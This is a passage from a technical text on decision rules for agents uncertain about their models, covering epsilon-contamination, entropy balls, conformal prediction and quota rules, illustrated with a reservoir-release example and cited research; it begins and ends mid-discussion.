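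The hot models could be retested because nobody had deleted them. Epstein and Schneider's rule has this advantage because it retests the original set. Retesting works here because hot and moderate models give different results for the past as well as the future, unlike a contrived model and its original, which differ only about the future.

### A case where the cost of trimming can be computed

Engineers sometimes trim by prediction on purpose and calculate what they lose by it. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) describes a designer who draws *N* random scenarios, each of which constrains the decision. Satisfying every constraint may lead to much worse results, so the designer discards *k* scenarios and chooses the best decision that satisfies the rest.

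Let *d* be the number of quantities to be chosen, and let ε be the largest acceptable probability that a new scenario's constraint will be violated. Write C(*n*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The decision meets the limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

C(*k* + *d* − 1, *k*) · Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *i*) ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k* + *d* − 1. The sum is the probability of at most *k* + *d* − 1 violations in *N* independent trials that each have a probability ε of violation. The factor in front allows for the designer's freedom to choose which scenarios to discard. The result holds for any method of choosing them, including removing whichever constraints cost the most.

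In Campi and Garatti's example, the scenarios are 2,000 random data points, and the task is to fit a cubic curve with the narrowest strip around it that contains the points. A narrower strip gives more precise predictions, but a new point is more likely to fall outside it. With δ set to 10⁻¹⁰ for each strip, the results include the following.

| Points discarded | Width of the strip | Bound on the chance that a new point falls outside |
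| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Discarding 4.5% of the points cuts the width by about two-thirds and raises the bound on the risk from 1.7% to 9.7%. A designer can look at the whole table before choosing a row, because the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each one. For the ten strips in the original comparison, that sum is at most 10⁻⁹.

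The theorem assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, which the designer doesn't have to know. Each constraint must be convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Every problem with finitely many constraints must have a unique best solution, and its acceptable decisions must fill a region rather than only a point or a line. The final decision must also violate every constraint that the designer discarded, which rules out discarding constraints that made no difference.

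Suppose the reservoir controller chooses how much water to release, and each model sets a maximum safe amount. Nine models allow a large release and the tenth allows only a trickle. If the ten models were independent draws from some distribution over models, the controller could calculate the effect of discarding the tenth. With δ = 5%, the bound on the share of models in that distribution whose limit the release would exceed rises from 26% to 39%. Ten models are too few to justify much confidence even without trimming.

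Independent draws are a strong assumption for models that people build. The 2022 group noted clear evidence that climate models are not independent, and ten related models give a designer less information than ten independent ones. The bound also ignores the size of the predicted losses, so a discarded model that predicts a loss of 1,000 adds no more to ε than one that predicts a loss of 0.01. A designer who fears a burst dam would need a separate limit on the losses that discarded models can predict.

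## Epsilon-contamination and other neighbourhoods of a reference model

Trimming removes a doubtful model altogether. A designer can instead pick a single best guess, the *reference model*, and let every other model change it only slightly. The best-known way to do this caps the weight of any other model's warning at a small number ε (epsilon), even if the warning is true. A far-fetched model can then no longer block a valuable action by predicting a trivial loss, but it still can by predicting a large enough one.

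### A best guess mixed with a little of anything

Let *m*₀ be the reference model. The *ε-contamination class* contains every model of the form

(1 − ε)·*m*₀ + ε·*q*,

where *q*, the *contaminant*, can be any model at all. With ε = 0.01, each member is 99 parts reference model to one part something else.

The statistician Peter Huber made this mixture a standard tool of robust statistics in the 1960s. He studied measurements in which a fraction ε are gross errors of an unknown kind, which can badly distort an ordinary average. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality*, credits Huber with first studying arbitrary contamination of a prior, in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, developed the idea further, treating ε as the amount of error that someone considers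 possible in their prior. Berger considered an answer good if any reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one, a test that Lavine (1987) quotes in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. This test is close to a unanimity rule applied to conclusions instead of actions.

The mixture has two interpretations, and they give different protection. In Huber's problem, the truth is a mixture because most measurements follow the reference model and a few don't. The true model is therefore in the class, and the unanimity rule's guarantee holds in full. *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) instead describes an agent who is 100(1 − ε)% certain of the reference model and fears that it is completely wrong. If that fear is justified, the true model may lie outside the class, and the guarantee is weaker.

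### How large a loss still blocks an action

By the averaging formula for mixtures, the gain of an action *a* under a member of the class is

(1 − ε)·gain(*a*, *m*₀) + ε·gain(*a*, *q*).

The first term is the same for every member of the class, so only the worst contaminant matters. Let *g* be the gain under the reference model and *L* the largest loss that any contaminant predicts. The unanimity rule permits the action if (1 − ε)·*g* − ε·*L* is at least zero, which means

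ε ≤ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

In the reservoir example, the nine ordinary models give a reference gain of 1 and the tenth predicts a loss of 1,000, so the rule permits the release if ε is at most 1/1001. With ε = 0.01, the rule would permit the release only if the reference gain were at least 1/99 of the worst loss, or about 10.1.

An averaging agent with a weight of 1/1001 on the tenth model would reach the same threshold. The two agents differ when there are many such models. Suppose a thousand contrived models each predict a loss of 1,000 from a different action, and every action has a reference gain of 1. An averaging agent that reserves 1% of its weight for these models must divide it among them, so each gets 0.001% and none blocks anything. Under contamination, the rule evaluates each action with the full 1% on the model that is worst for that action, so it blocks all thousand actions. Adding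 more models that predict the same loss from the same action makes no difference under contamination.

Rearranging the test gives a limit on the expected loss when the reference model is wrong. If the rule permits an action, the expected loss under any contaminant is at most *g*·(1 − ε)/ε, where *g* is the expected gain under the reference model. With ε = 0.01, the true expected loss is at most 99 times *g* if one of the contaminants is the true model. Full unanimity over the same models would allow no expected loss.

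The cap fails if losses have no limit. For any ε above zero, some contaminant then predicts a loss large enough to block the action, so a single model can again veto it. Gilboa and Marinacci find a similar argument in Pascal's wager. If salvation is infinitely good, a pious life has the higher expected utility at every positive probability that God exists, so Pascal did not need to specify the probability. Likewise, an infinitely bad outcome would rule out an action at any positive probability. The designer therefore has to set a worst possible utility. Lowering it from −1,000 to −1,000,000 cuts the largest ε that permits the release from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

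### Axioms for a capped worst case

Nishimura and Ozaki show which preferences lead to this class. They start from five standard axioms and add two that involve ε. One says that no option beats a lottery that pays its best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. The other says, roughly, that once an ε share of an option's worst outcome is set aside, the rest obeys ordinary expected utility. Together the axioms are equivalent to scoring each option by

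(1 − ε)·(expected utility under *m*₀) + ε·(utility of the worst outcome).

This is maxmin over the contamination class, and it can permit actions that unanimity blocks. If the dam might burst whether or not the gates open, both options have the same worst outcome, so the ε terms cancel and maxmin permits the release for any ε below 1. The unanimity rule still blocks the release if ε is above 1/1001, because the class includes a contaminant under which the release bursts the dam and closed gates would have saved it.

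Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, derives both kinds of rule for a single agent. When the agent can postpone a choice, it follows Bewley's unanimity rule over a set Δ of probability distributions. When it can't, it scores each option by giving weight 1 − ε to its current best guess and ε to the worst case in Δ. Under the main axiom, mixing two options with a third can reverse their ranking only if the mixing provides a better hedge for the option that ranked lower.

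Kopylov offers this as a model of behaviour, but it also suggests a sensible design for the reservoir. The tenth model keeps its full veto while the controller can wait for an inspection, but the veto is capped at ε if the controller must decide tonight. This would help little if the controller could always wait, because the full veto would then never lapse.

### What data do to the cap

Suppose a contaminant gave the observed data *r* times the probability that the reference model gave them. By Bayes' rule, its weight in the mixture changes from ε to

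ε·*r* / (1 − ε + ε·*r*).

The table starts from ε = 0.01. Its last column gives the largest loss an action can have under the contaminant without being blocked, if its gain under the reference model is 1.

| Fit relative to the reference model | Weight after the data | Largest loss that does not block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times worse | 0.01% | 9,900 |
| Equal | 1% | 99 |
| 10 times better | 9% | 9.9 |
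| 100 times better | 50% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times better | 91% | 0.099 |

This looks reasonable for ordinary rivals, which gain influence when they predict well and lose it when they predict badly. But a contrived copy of the reference model always fits the data equally well, so it stays at 1%. Since it predicts a loss of 1,000, it blocks the release no matter how many earlier releases were harmless. With ε = 0.0001, it would never have blocked the release. Whether such a copy blocks the release therefore depends on the designer's choice of ε, not on the data.

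Allowing *any* contaminant causes a worse problem, because some contaminant will have predicted the exact data with certainty, as did the models that made the likelihood cutoff fail. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, such a contaminant fits about 450 times better than a reference model that gives heads a probability of 0.7, and its weight rises from 1% to 82%. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the matching contaminant has practically all the weight, and it can predict anything about the next toss. An agent that updates every member of the class separately therefore loses the cap as it learns and ends up with the full single-model veto.

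In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove a related result for arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. They begin with an example that causes no trouble. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 91%, and miscounting the coins as 100 barely changes this.

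Results change when the data are measurements on a continuous scale. A reading with enough decimal places has a tiny probability under any typical model, so a very small change to the model as a whole can alter that probability by a large factor. Raising the probability under some parameter values and lowering it under others can move the posterior towards almost any conclusion that the original prior allowed. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

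A designer can keep the cap by updating only the reference model and then forming a new ε-neighbourhood around it. No contaminant's weight then exceeds ε, but the weight of a rival that has predicted the data 100 times better also returns to 1%. The designer would have to notice such a rival and add it to the reference model separately.

### Restricting the contaminants

The more common remedy is to limit what *q* can be. Berger and Berliner contaminate a prior over an unknown quantity and consider three classes of contaminant: all distributions, those that are symmetric with a single peak, and those that leave the contaminated prior with a single peak. In *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) work out how far the conclusions can vary when the contaminants themselves have a single peak.

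An example from Sivaganesan shows how much the restriction matters. The reference prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and one measurement has an error variance of 1. The analyst finds the interval that has a 95% probability under the reference prior, then calculates how far this probability can move when ε = 0.1. The middle column gives the range with no restriction on the contaminants. The last column gives the range for the same intervals when the contaminants must leave the prior with a single peak at 0. Sivaganesan also limits the height of the peak so that the contaminant can't concentrate there, though this limit had little or no effect on the results.

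| Measurement | Any contaminant | Prior must keep its single peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

An unrestricted contaminant can put its whole 10% on one value just outside the interval, close to the measurement. Few people's beliefs have a spike like that, so excluding such contaminants seems reasonable when estimating a quantity.

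The same restriction is harder to justify for an agent that must avoid disasters. Suppose the release puts a stress between 0 and 100 on the dam, the reference model's most likely value is 10, and the dam bursts above 90. An unrestricted contaminant can put all its probability above 90. A contaminant that must also peak at 10 can put at most one-ninth there, which happens when its probability is spread evenly from 10 to 100. The restriction therefore raises the largest ε that permits the release from 0.1% to 0.9%. But if a hidden crack concentrates the stress near 100, the true model has a second peak there. The restriction excludes this model for the same reason it excludes a contrived one, so it has the same fault as trimming by prediction.

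Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, fix the probabilities of a few intervals and let the contaminant vary only within them. They argue that people are usually less sure about a distribution's tails than its middle, and suggest starting with an ε of 0.1 in the middle and 0.4 in the tails. They show how to find the interval that contributes most to the spread in the answer. In one example, the probability of a hypothesis could vary by 0.21, mainly because of the middle interval. Asking an expert for one more probability, to split that interval in two, cut the spread to 0.09.

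This procedure would show the reservoir's designer that the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of a burst. If an engineer fixed that chance at 1 in 10,000 for the reference model and every contaminant, the release would have a gain of about 0.9 and pass at any ε. The safety of the decision would then depend on the engineer's number, because the contaminants would no longer protect against an error in it.

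### Relative-entropy balls

Economists often measure closeness to the reference model by *relative entropy*. For a model *m*, this is

*D*(*m*, *m*₀) = Σ *m*(*x*)·log(*m*(*x*)/*m*₀(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as *m* favours outcomes that *m*₀ considers unlikely. An *entropy ball* contains every model whose relative entropy is at most a chosen radius. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use methods of this kind for decision makers who distrust their own model of the economy. A variant that Balter and Pelsser list in *Sets of Indistinguishable Models* has no sharp boundary. It allows every model but adds a penalty proportional to relative entropy, so a distant model must predict a larger loss to affect the decision.

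Entropy balls and contamination sets place different limits on the probability of a disaster. The next table gives the highest chance of a burst on one night that each set allows, with a radius of 0.01 for entropy balls and ε = 0.01 for contamination sets. The unanimity rule permits the release if this chance is at most 0.1%.

| Chance of a burst in the reference model | Highest chance in the entropy ball | Highest chance under contamination |
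| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 1.01% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.00% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 1.00% |
| Zero | Zero | 1.00% |

Contamination allows about the same chance of disaster whatever probability the reference model assigns to it. The entropy ball allows less as that probability falls, and permits the release in the last two rows. If the reference model gives a disaster zero probability, no finite radius includes a model in which it can happen, because any such model has infinite relative entropy. This easily excludes contrived disasters, but it also excludes any real disaster that the makers of the reference model failed to consider. I consider this the worse of the two defects for a safety rule.

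### Setting the radius by what a test could detect

Radii such as 0.01 mean little by themselves, so Hansen and Sargent guide the choice with a *detection-error probability*. A statistician sees a record of a given length, produced by either the reference model or an alternative, and picks the model that assigns it the higher probability. The detection-error probability is the average of the statistician's error rates when the reference model is true and when the alternative is true. It is near 50% for models that are almost impossible to tell apart and near zero for those that are easy to separate. The designer chooses a radius for which the worst-case model would still be hard to distinguish from the reference model.

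For example, let the reference model be a fair coin and the alternative a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With 100 tosses, the statistician wrongly rejects the fair coin 14% of the time and wrongly accepts it 18% of the time, for an average error of 16%. With 1,000 tosses, the average is below 0.1%. A designer who includes every alternative with an average error of at least 10% would include the biased coin after 100 tosses but not after 1,000.

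In macroeconomics, this method helps test whether an explanation based on doubt is plausible. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work in which modest doubts about a model have the same effects on choices and asset prices as a very strong dislike of risk. Detection errors are used to judge whether the doubts are modest, since an investor could reasonably worry about a model that the available data would often fail to rule out.

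The method is less suited to rare disasters. Suppose that releases never burst the dam under the reference model, but each release has a 1% chance of doing so under an alternative. Over 100 releases, the statistician never errs if the reference model is true, but has a 37% chance of seeing no burst and picking the wrong model if the alternative is true. The average error rate is 18%, so the alternative belongs in the set by the 10% standard. But its relative entropy is infinite, so no entropy ball around this reference model contains it.

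A designer could omit the neighbourhood and apply the 10% standard directly to the alternatives. The controller would then need a record of about 1,610 releases before another was permitted. Walley's model and a likelihood cutoff required a similar number because all three approaches assume that every release carries the same risk.

A contrived model that predicts a burst only when gate 3 opens has a detection error of exactly 50% on any record in which the gate stayed shut. A criterion based only on detectability would therefore keep the model in the set, however long the record is. Detection errors work well for models that are slightly wrong all the time, but they can't exclude a model that is wrong about one untried action.

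### Who chooses the reference model and ε

The reference model has most of the weight, so its errors matter more than those of any contaminant. If it predicts a gain of 20 from the release instead of 1, the action passes at ε = 0.01, and the limit on the true loss rises from 99 to 1,980. Designers under pressure to make an agent more useful could get this result by choosing an optimistic reference model, without changing ε. Having different people choose the model and ε might help.

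Berger and Berliner study choosing the prior in the class that best predicted the data. This can improve an estimate, but it leaves the agent with a single prior, so there is no other prior to veto an action. A designer could use the method to improve the reference model, provided the agent then consults a new neighbourhood around the result.

People also disagree about what ε measures. Statisticians use it for the amount of error they consider possible in the reference prior, while Kopylov uses it for how strongly an agent dislikes ambiguity. Kopylov cites a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson that estimated the average weight people put on the least favourable case at 0.768, though other experiments gave mixed results. A controller with this ε would need a reference gain of about 3,300 to risk a loss of 1,000. But the estimate describes people's caution in a laboratory, so it isn't evidence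 of how often a reservoir model fails. A record of how often comparable models have failed would be better evidence, if the designer could find enough such models.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a trade-off between best guesses and the bad outcomes that doubts bring to mind. Considering only the best guess ignores dangers worth considering, while considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times. A value of ε between 0 and 1 is a compromise between the two, but the mathematics gives no reason to choose one such value over another.

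Even a class that allows any contaminant can understate the probability of a catastrophe. Its contaminants assign probabilities only to outcomes that the designer has described, so a kind of disaster missing from the description gets no weight. A described disaster can also be more probable than the class allows. Owhadi and colleagues compare a normal distribution with others that have the same mean and standard deviation. The normal distribution gives a deviation of at least six standard deviations a probability of about two in a billion, while the most extreme alternative gives it 1 in 36. They call this comparison almost perversely extreme, because a moderate amount of data would expose the alternative. But a distribution that looks normal in the middle and has somewhat fatter tails could go unnoticed for a long time. If a six-deviation flood bursts the dam and its true probability is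 2%, a class with a normal reference model and ε = 0.01 gives it a probability of at most about 1%.

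## Conformal prediction and coverage guarantees without a prior

Walley's limit on prior strength, the cutoff on posterior weight and the ε of a contamination class all rest on judgements that the data don't settle. *Conformal prediction* needs neither a prior nor a correct model. It puts a set around any forecast, and the designer chooses how often that set may miss the true outcome. It assumes that the new case resembles the old ones and needs more past cases when fewer misses are allowed, so it is a weak defence against rare disasters.

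### From past errors to a prediction set

*Split* conformal prediction is a widely used version, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Suppose the reservoir controller forecasts how far the river will rise downstream after a release. *Coverage* is the probability that a set built from data contains its target, here the actual rise. In this section, *a* stands for the error rate that the designer accepts, not for an action. The method has four steps.

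1. Split the past releases into two groups. Fit the forecasting model on one group and hold back the other, the *calibration cases*.
2. Give each of the *n* calibration cases a *score* that is large when the model did badly. The simplest score is the size of the forecast error.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up.
4. The *prediction set* for tonight contains every outcome whose score would be at most the cutoff.

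With 99 calibration cases and *a* = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is an error of 12 centimetres and the model forecasts a rise of 40 centimetres tonight, the prediction set runs from 28 to 52 centimetres.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and tonight's case are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probabilities. If no scores tie, tonight's score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on. The prediction set contains the actual rise exactly when tonight's score is among the 95 smallest, which has probability 95/100. In general, the probability is the cutoff's position divided by *n* + 1, and rounding the position up ensures that this is at least 1 − *a*.

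A bad forecasting model makes the prediction set wider but doesn't reduce its coverage. Like Walley's model, conformal prediction rules out contrived models by assumption, which also rules out the possibility of a real crack that only tonight's release would expose.

### Turning a set of outcomes into a set of models

A prediction set contains outcomes, such as river levels, whereas the unanimity rule needs models that give those outcomes probabilities. The most direct conversion is to admit every distribution that gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − *a*. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that an action's worst expected loss over this class is

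worst loss inside the set + *a* × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The class resembles ε-contamination, with the whole prediction set in place of the reference model. The reservoir's tenth model is certain of a burst, so it lies outside the class, but some members give a burst a probability as high as *a*. With the same gains as before, the unanimity rule permits the release if *a* is at most 1/1001, as under contamination.

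The true distribution may lie outside this class. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as tonight's outcome. For any particular set of calibration cases, the probability that the prediction set contains the next outcome can be higher or lower. If the 99 cases are independent draws with no ties, there is a 44% chance that this probability is below 95%. Using the 98th smallest score as the cutoff instead of the 95th reduces that chance to 4%. A designer who relies on the unanimity rule should make an adjustment like this.

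*Conformalized credal sets* apply the method to distributions instead of outcomes. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), each training case comes with a probability distribution over the possible labels, and the aim is a credal set that contains the true distribution for a new case with high probability. The implementation in *probly* (2026) scores each calibration case by the *total variation distance* between the forecast and the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The cutoff becomes the radius of a ball around the new forecast. Models in a ball of radius *r* can give a burst a probability up to *r* higher than the forecast does, so the release passes only if the forecast probability of a burst plus *r* is at most 1/1001.

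This produces a plausible set, but the designer must know the true distribution for each calibration case. When several doctors label the same X-ray, their vote shares can stand in for that distribution. For a dam, however, nobody can observe that a particular release had a 0.3% chance of causing a burst. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) adds that the choice of score reintroduces some subjectivity.

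*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) builds credal sets from several training sets, each with its own distribution, such as records from different reservoirs. One construction fits a model to each training set, forms an ε-contamination class around each model and takes the convex hull of these classes. Another caps the probability of each outcome. In the paper's example, the highest probabilities that any of four fitted models gives to the three outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by 0.8 gives caps of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the credal set contains every distribution within these caps.

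Another construction uses observed frequencies to set lower limits on probabilities, and it can exclude too many distributions. In the example, the possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 10. One training set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other has six 5s and two 6s. The construction requires a probability of at least 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. The second training set has no 4s, so its own frequencies violate the first limit. Every distribution in the credal set also gives zero probability to the numbers that neither training set contains, even if one of those numbers stands for a burst dam.

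Caprio and colleagues assume that the true distribution lies in the credal set and leave a guarantee of this to future work. Their theorems are useful for bounding the errors of a learner whose set contains the true distribution, but they don't help a designer check whether it does.

A *model confidence set* contains models from the start but has a different guarantee. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, begin with a finite list of models and test whether all of them have the same expected loss. Each time the test finds a difference, they remove a poor performer and test again. With enough data, the remaining models include the best ones on the list with a probability of at least about 1 − *a*. The user picks the criterion for "best", so even the best model may be false, and the guarantee doesn't cover models left off the list. When the data are uninformative, many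 models remain. Like a likelihood cutoff, the test can't distinguish a contrived copy from its original.

### Acting on a prediction set

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask how a cautious agent should use a prediction set. Their agent maximises its *value at risk*, the highest utility it can count on with probability at least 1 − *a*. They prove that if *a* is below 0.5 and the agent knows only that its prediction sets have coverage of 1 − *a*, the best policy in the worst case is maxmin over the outcomes in the set. They also prove that an agent that knew all the probabilities would lose nothing by acting this way, provided the prediction sets suit its utilities.

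One of their experiments chooses treatments from chest X-rays, with these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, ordering more tests has a worst-case utility of 7, compared with 3 for antibiotics or quarantine, so the maxmin choice is to order more tests. An agent that maximised expected utility from calibrated probabilities chose no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this to below 10% at *a* = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. On film recommendations with *a* = 0.05, the method recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%.

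The optimality result doesn't carry over to unanimity. Suppose the default is no action and the prediction set contains "normal" and COVID-19. Under maxmin, the hospital orders more tests, because they have a worst case of 4, compared with 0 for no action. Under unanimity, the patient goes untreated, because every treatment has a negative gain if the patient is healthy. A hospital using unanimity would probably do better with more tests as the default.

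Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the remaining outcomes are. At *a* = 0.05, an agent can have the same value at risk whether the other 5% of cases bring a wet field or a burst dam. Wang and Dobriban's formula includes these outcomes. They repeated the X-ray experiment with the losses from severe mistakes multiplied by ten. Suppose *a* = 0.1 and the prediction set contains only "normal". Taking no action loses nothing if the patient is healthy but up to 100 otherwise, so its worst expected loss is 10. Ordering more tests loses at most 6, so an agent using Wang and Dobriban's rule orders them, while one using maxmin over the prediction set takes no action. In the experiment, Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, while the losses of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as *a* grew.

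### Averages and rare disasters

The basic conformal guarantee is *marginal*, so it averages over all cases. *Conditional* coverage would hold for each kind of case separately. If storms come on 5% of nights, prediction sets that always succeed on calm nights and always fail in storms still have 95% marginal coverage. Kiyani and colleagues note that no method can guarantee fully conditional coverage from finite data. A designer can require coverage within a few groups chosen in advance, such as stormy and calm nights, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

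Averaging can hide a dangerous action in the same way. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe whenever it chooses surgery. The paper requires coverage to hold separately for each action, among the cases in which the agent takes that action, and provides a method for a finite list of actions. This stricter requirement can make the agent return to a safe default in borderline cases.

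Sample size is also a problem for rare disasters. The cutoff is one of the *n* scores only if its position, (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), is at most *n*, which requires *n* to be at least (1 − *a*)/*a*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that with fewer cases the cutoff is infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Coverage is then certain but uninformative, and the agent again admits every model.

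| Error rate | Calibration cases needed | Time at one release a night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | under 3 weeks |
| 1% | 99 | about 3 months |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 2,700 years |

At the threshold of 1/1001, the reservoir controller needs 1,000 harmless releases, as many as in Walley's model with *s* = 1. The numbers match because both methods bound the chance of a first burst after *n* harmless releases by 1/(*n* + 1). A better forecasting model doesn't lower the number of releases needed, because the proof uses only the ranks of the scores. An engineer's theory of how dams fail might justify a smaller number, but the guarantee would then depend on that theory.

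### When the agent's actions change the data

Exchangeability usually fails for an agent that changes its behaviour. The reservoir's records reflect the old operator's choices, and a controller that makes larger releases will produce different outcomes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a planner sets its safety distance from data on how a pedestrian moves, but the pedestrian reacts to the planner's new policy, so the distance may no longer be right. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*.

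Choosing between actions can void the guarantee even if the environment stays the same. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) study problems in which the outcome depends on the action, so each action has its own prediction set. They point out that 95% coverage for each action does not guarantee 95% coverage for the action chosen. Suppose there are twenty actions, and each one's prediction set is wrong in a different 5% of cases. If a wrong set always makes its action look the best, a maxmin agent chooses an action with a wrong set every time, so coverage for the actions it takes is zero.

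They fix this by choosing the policy on one part of the data, then calibrating on another. The calibration uses only past cases in which the recorded action matches the one the new policy would take, and weights each case by 1 divided by the probability that the old policy took that action. This restores coverage for the chosen action if the records are independent draws, the new case comes from the same population, and the designer knows the old policy's probabilities. If the old operator never opened gate 3, there are no matching cases for that action. For data that drift for other reasons, such as a changing climate, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also uses weighted scores, but coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on the drift.

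*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a default policy already known to be safe. It limits a new policy's probability of taking any action to a fixed multiple of the safe policy's probability. With a limit of 20, if the safe policy takes an action on one night in 1,000, the new policy can take it on at most one night in 50. The method uses data from the safe policy to find the highest limit that keeps the estimated risk within the designer's tolerance. An action that the safe policy never takes remains forbidden, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids unprecedented events. The method assumes that the environment responds to each action as it did before, and that the agent can calculate both policies' probabilities. In an experiment on designing molecules, moderate limits sometimes improved the results by reducing trials of infeasible designs.

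This guarantee covers only the expected risk. With a tolerance of 5%, one deployed policy in twenty could fail every time if the others never failed. The guarantee also requires exact weights, which soon take too much computation, as Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They approximate the weights and add a safety margin for the largest underestimate of risk among a finite list of candidate policies. They also assume there is a known safe policy to fall back on. Their method keeps the chosen policy's risk within the tolerance with high probability, but the proof holds only in the limit of many rounds. It therefore gives no guarantee for the first few deployments, when a single burst of failures would be enough to cause harm.

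Weighting can also increase the number of past cases a designer needs. A weighted prediction set is informative only if the past cases hold at least 1 − *a* of the total weight, including the weight of tonight's case. If tonight's case has ten times the average weight of a past case, an error rate of one in a million requires about ten million past cases.

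## Supermajority rules and duplicated models

Most of the methods so far change which models the agent consults and then require all of them to agree. A supermajority rule keeps every model in the set but lets the agent act when enough of them agree. This prevents a single model from vetoing an action, and no one has to decide which models are contrived. However, the decision depends on how many similar models the set contains, and that number may have little to do with the evidence.

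### Counting approvals

A model *approves* an action if the action's gain under that model is at least zero, and *objects* otherwise. A *quota rule* permits an action if at least a share *q* of the models approve. Unanimity is the case *q* = 1. In the reservoir example, nine of the ten models approve tonight's release, so it passes a quota of 90%.

Now suppose someone adds an exact copy of the tenth model. The share of models approving the release is then nine out of eleven, or 82%, so the same quota blocks it, although the copy contains no new information. Adding copies can also allow an action that the quota would otherwise block. If only one model approved the release and the other nine predicted a burst dam, adding 80 copies of the approving model would bring the share to 81 out of 90, and the release would pass.

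Adding copies or mixtures of models already in the set makes no difference to a unanimity rule, which depends only on the smallest gain over the set. Mixtures do affect a quota, however. Suppose an action is acceptable under nine of ten models, but not under the tenth or any half-and-half mixture of the tenth with one of the others. Adding those nine mixtures to the set cuts the share of models under which the action is acceptable from nine out of ten to nine out of nineteen.

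The quota also weakens the safety guarantee, because it can permit an action that the true model rejects. With a 90% quota, the designer knows only that at most 10% of the models reject a permitted action. This limits the chance of a harmful action to 10% only if the true model is no more likely to reject the action than a model picked at random.

### Losses that the count ignores

A quota rule has the same result whether the tenth model predicts a loss of 0.01 or 1,000. Unanimity also ignores the size of losses, but when it makes a mistake, the agent stays at its default. The 90% quota permits tonight's release, which even an agent that averaged the ten models' predictions with equal weights would refuse.

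A designer could also require that no model in the minority predicts a loss above some limit. Minority models that predict smaller losses would not block an action, but a contrived model could again block one by predicting a large enough loss.

The quota can also permit a set of actions that together are far worse than the default under every model. Suppose the controller considers ten actions whose gains add together. Each has a gain of +1 under nine models and −1,000 under the other one, and the model that gives the loss is different for each action. The quota permits all ten actions, but their combined gain under every model is 9 − 1,000 = −991. Unanimity rules this out, because gains of at least zero can't add up to a loss. Applying the quota to whole plans would avoid this example, if the agent knew in advance which actions it would combine.

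### Cycles

Suppose the reservoir's gates have three positions, with the following expected utilities under three models.

| Model | Shut | Half open | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
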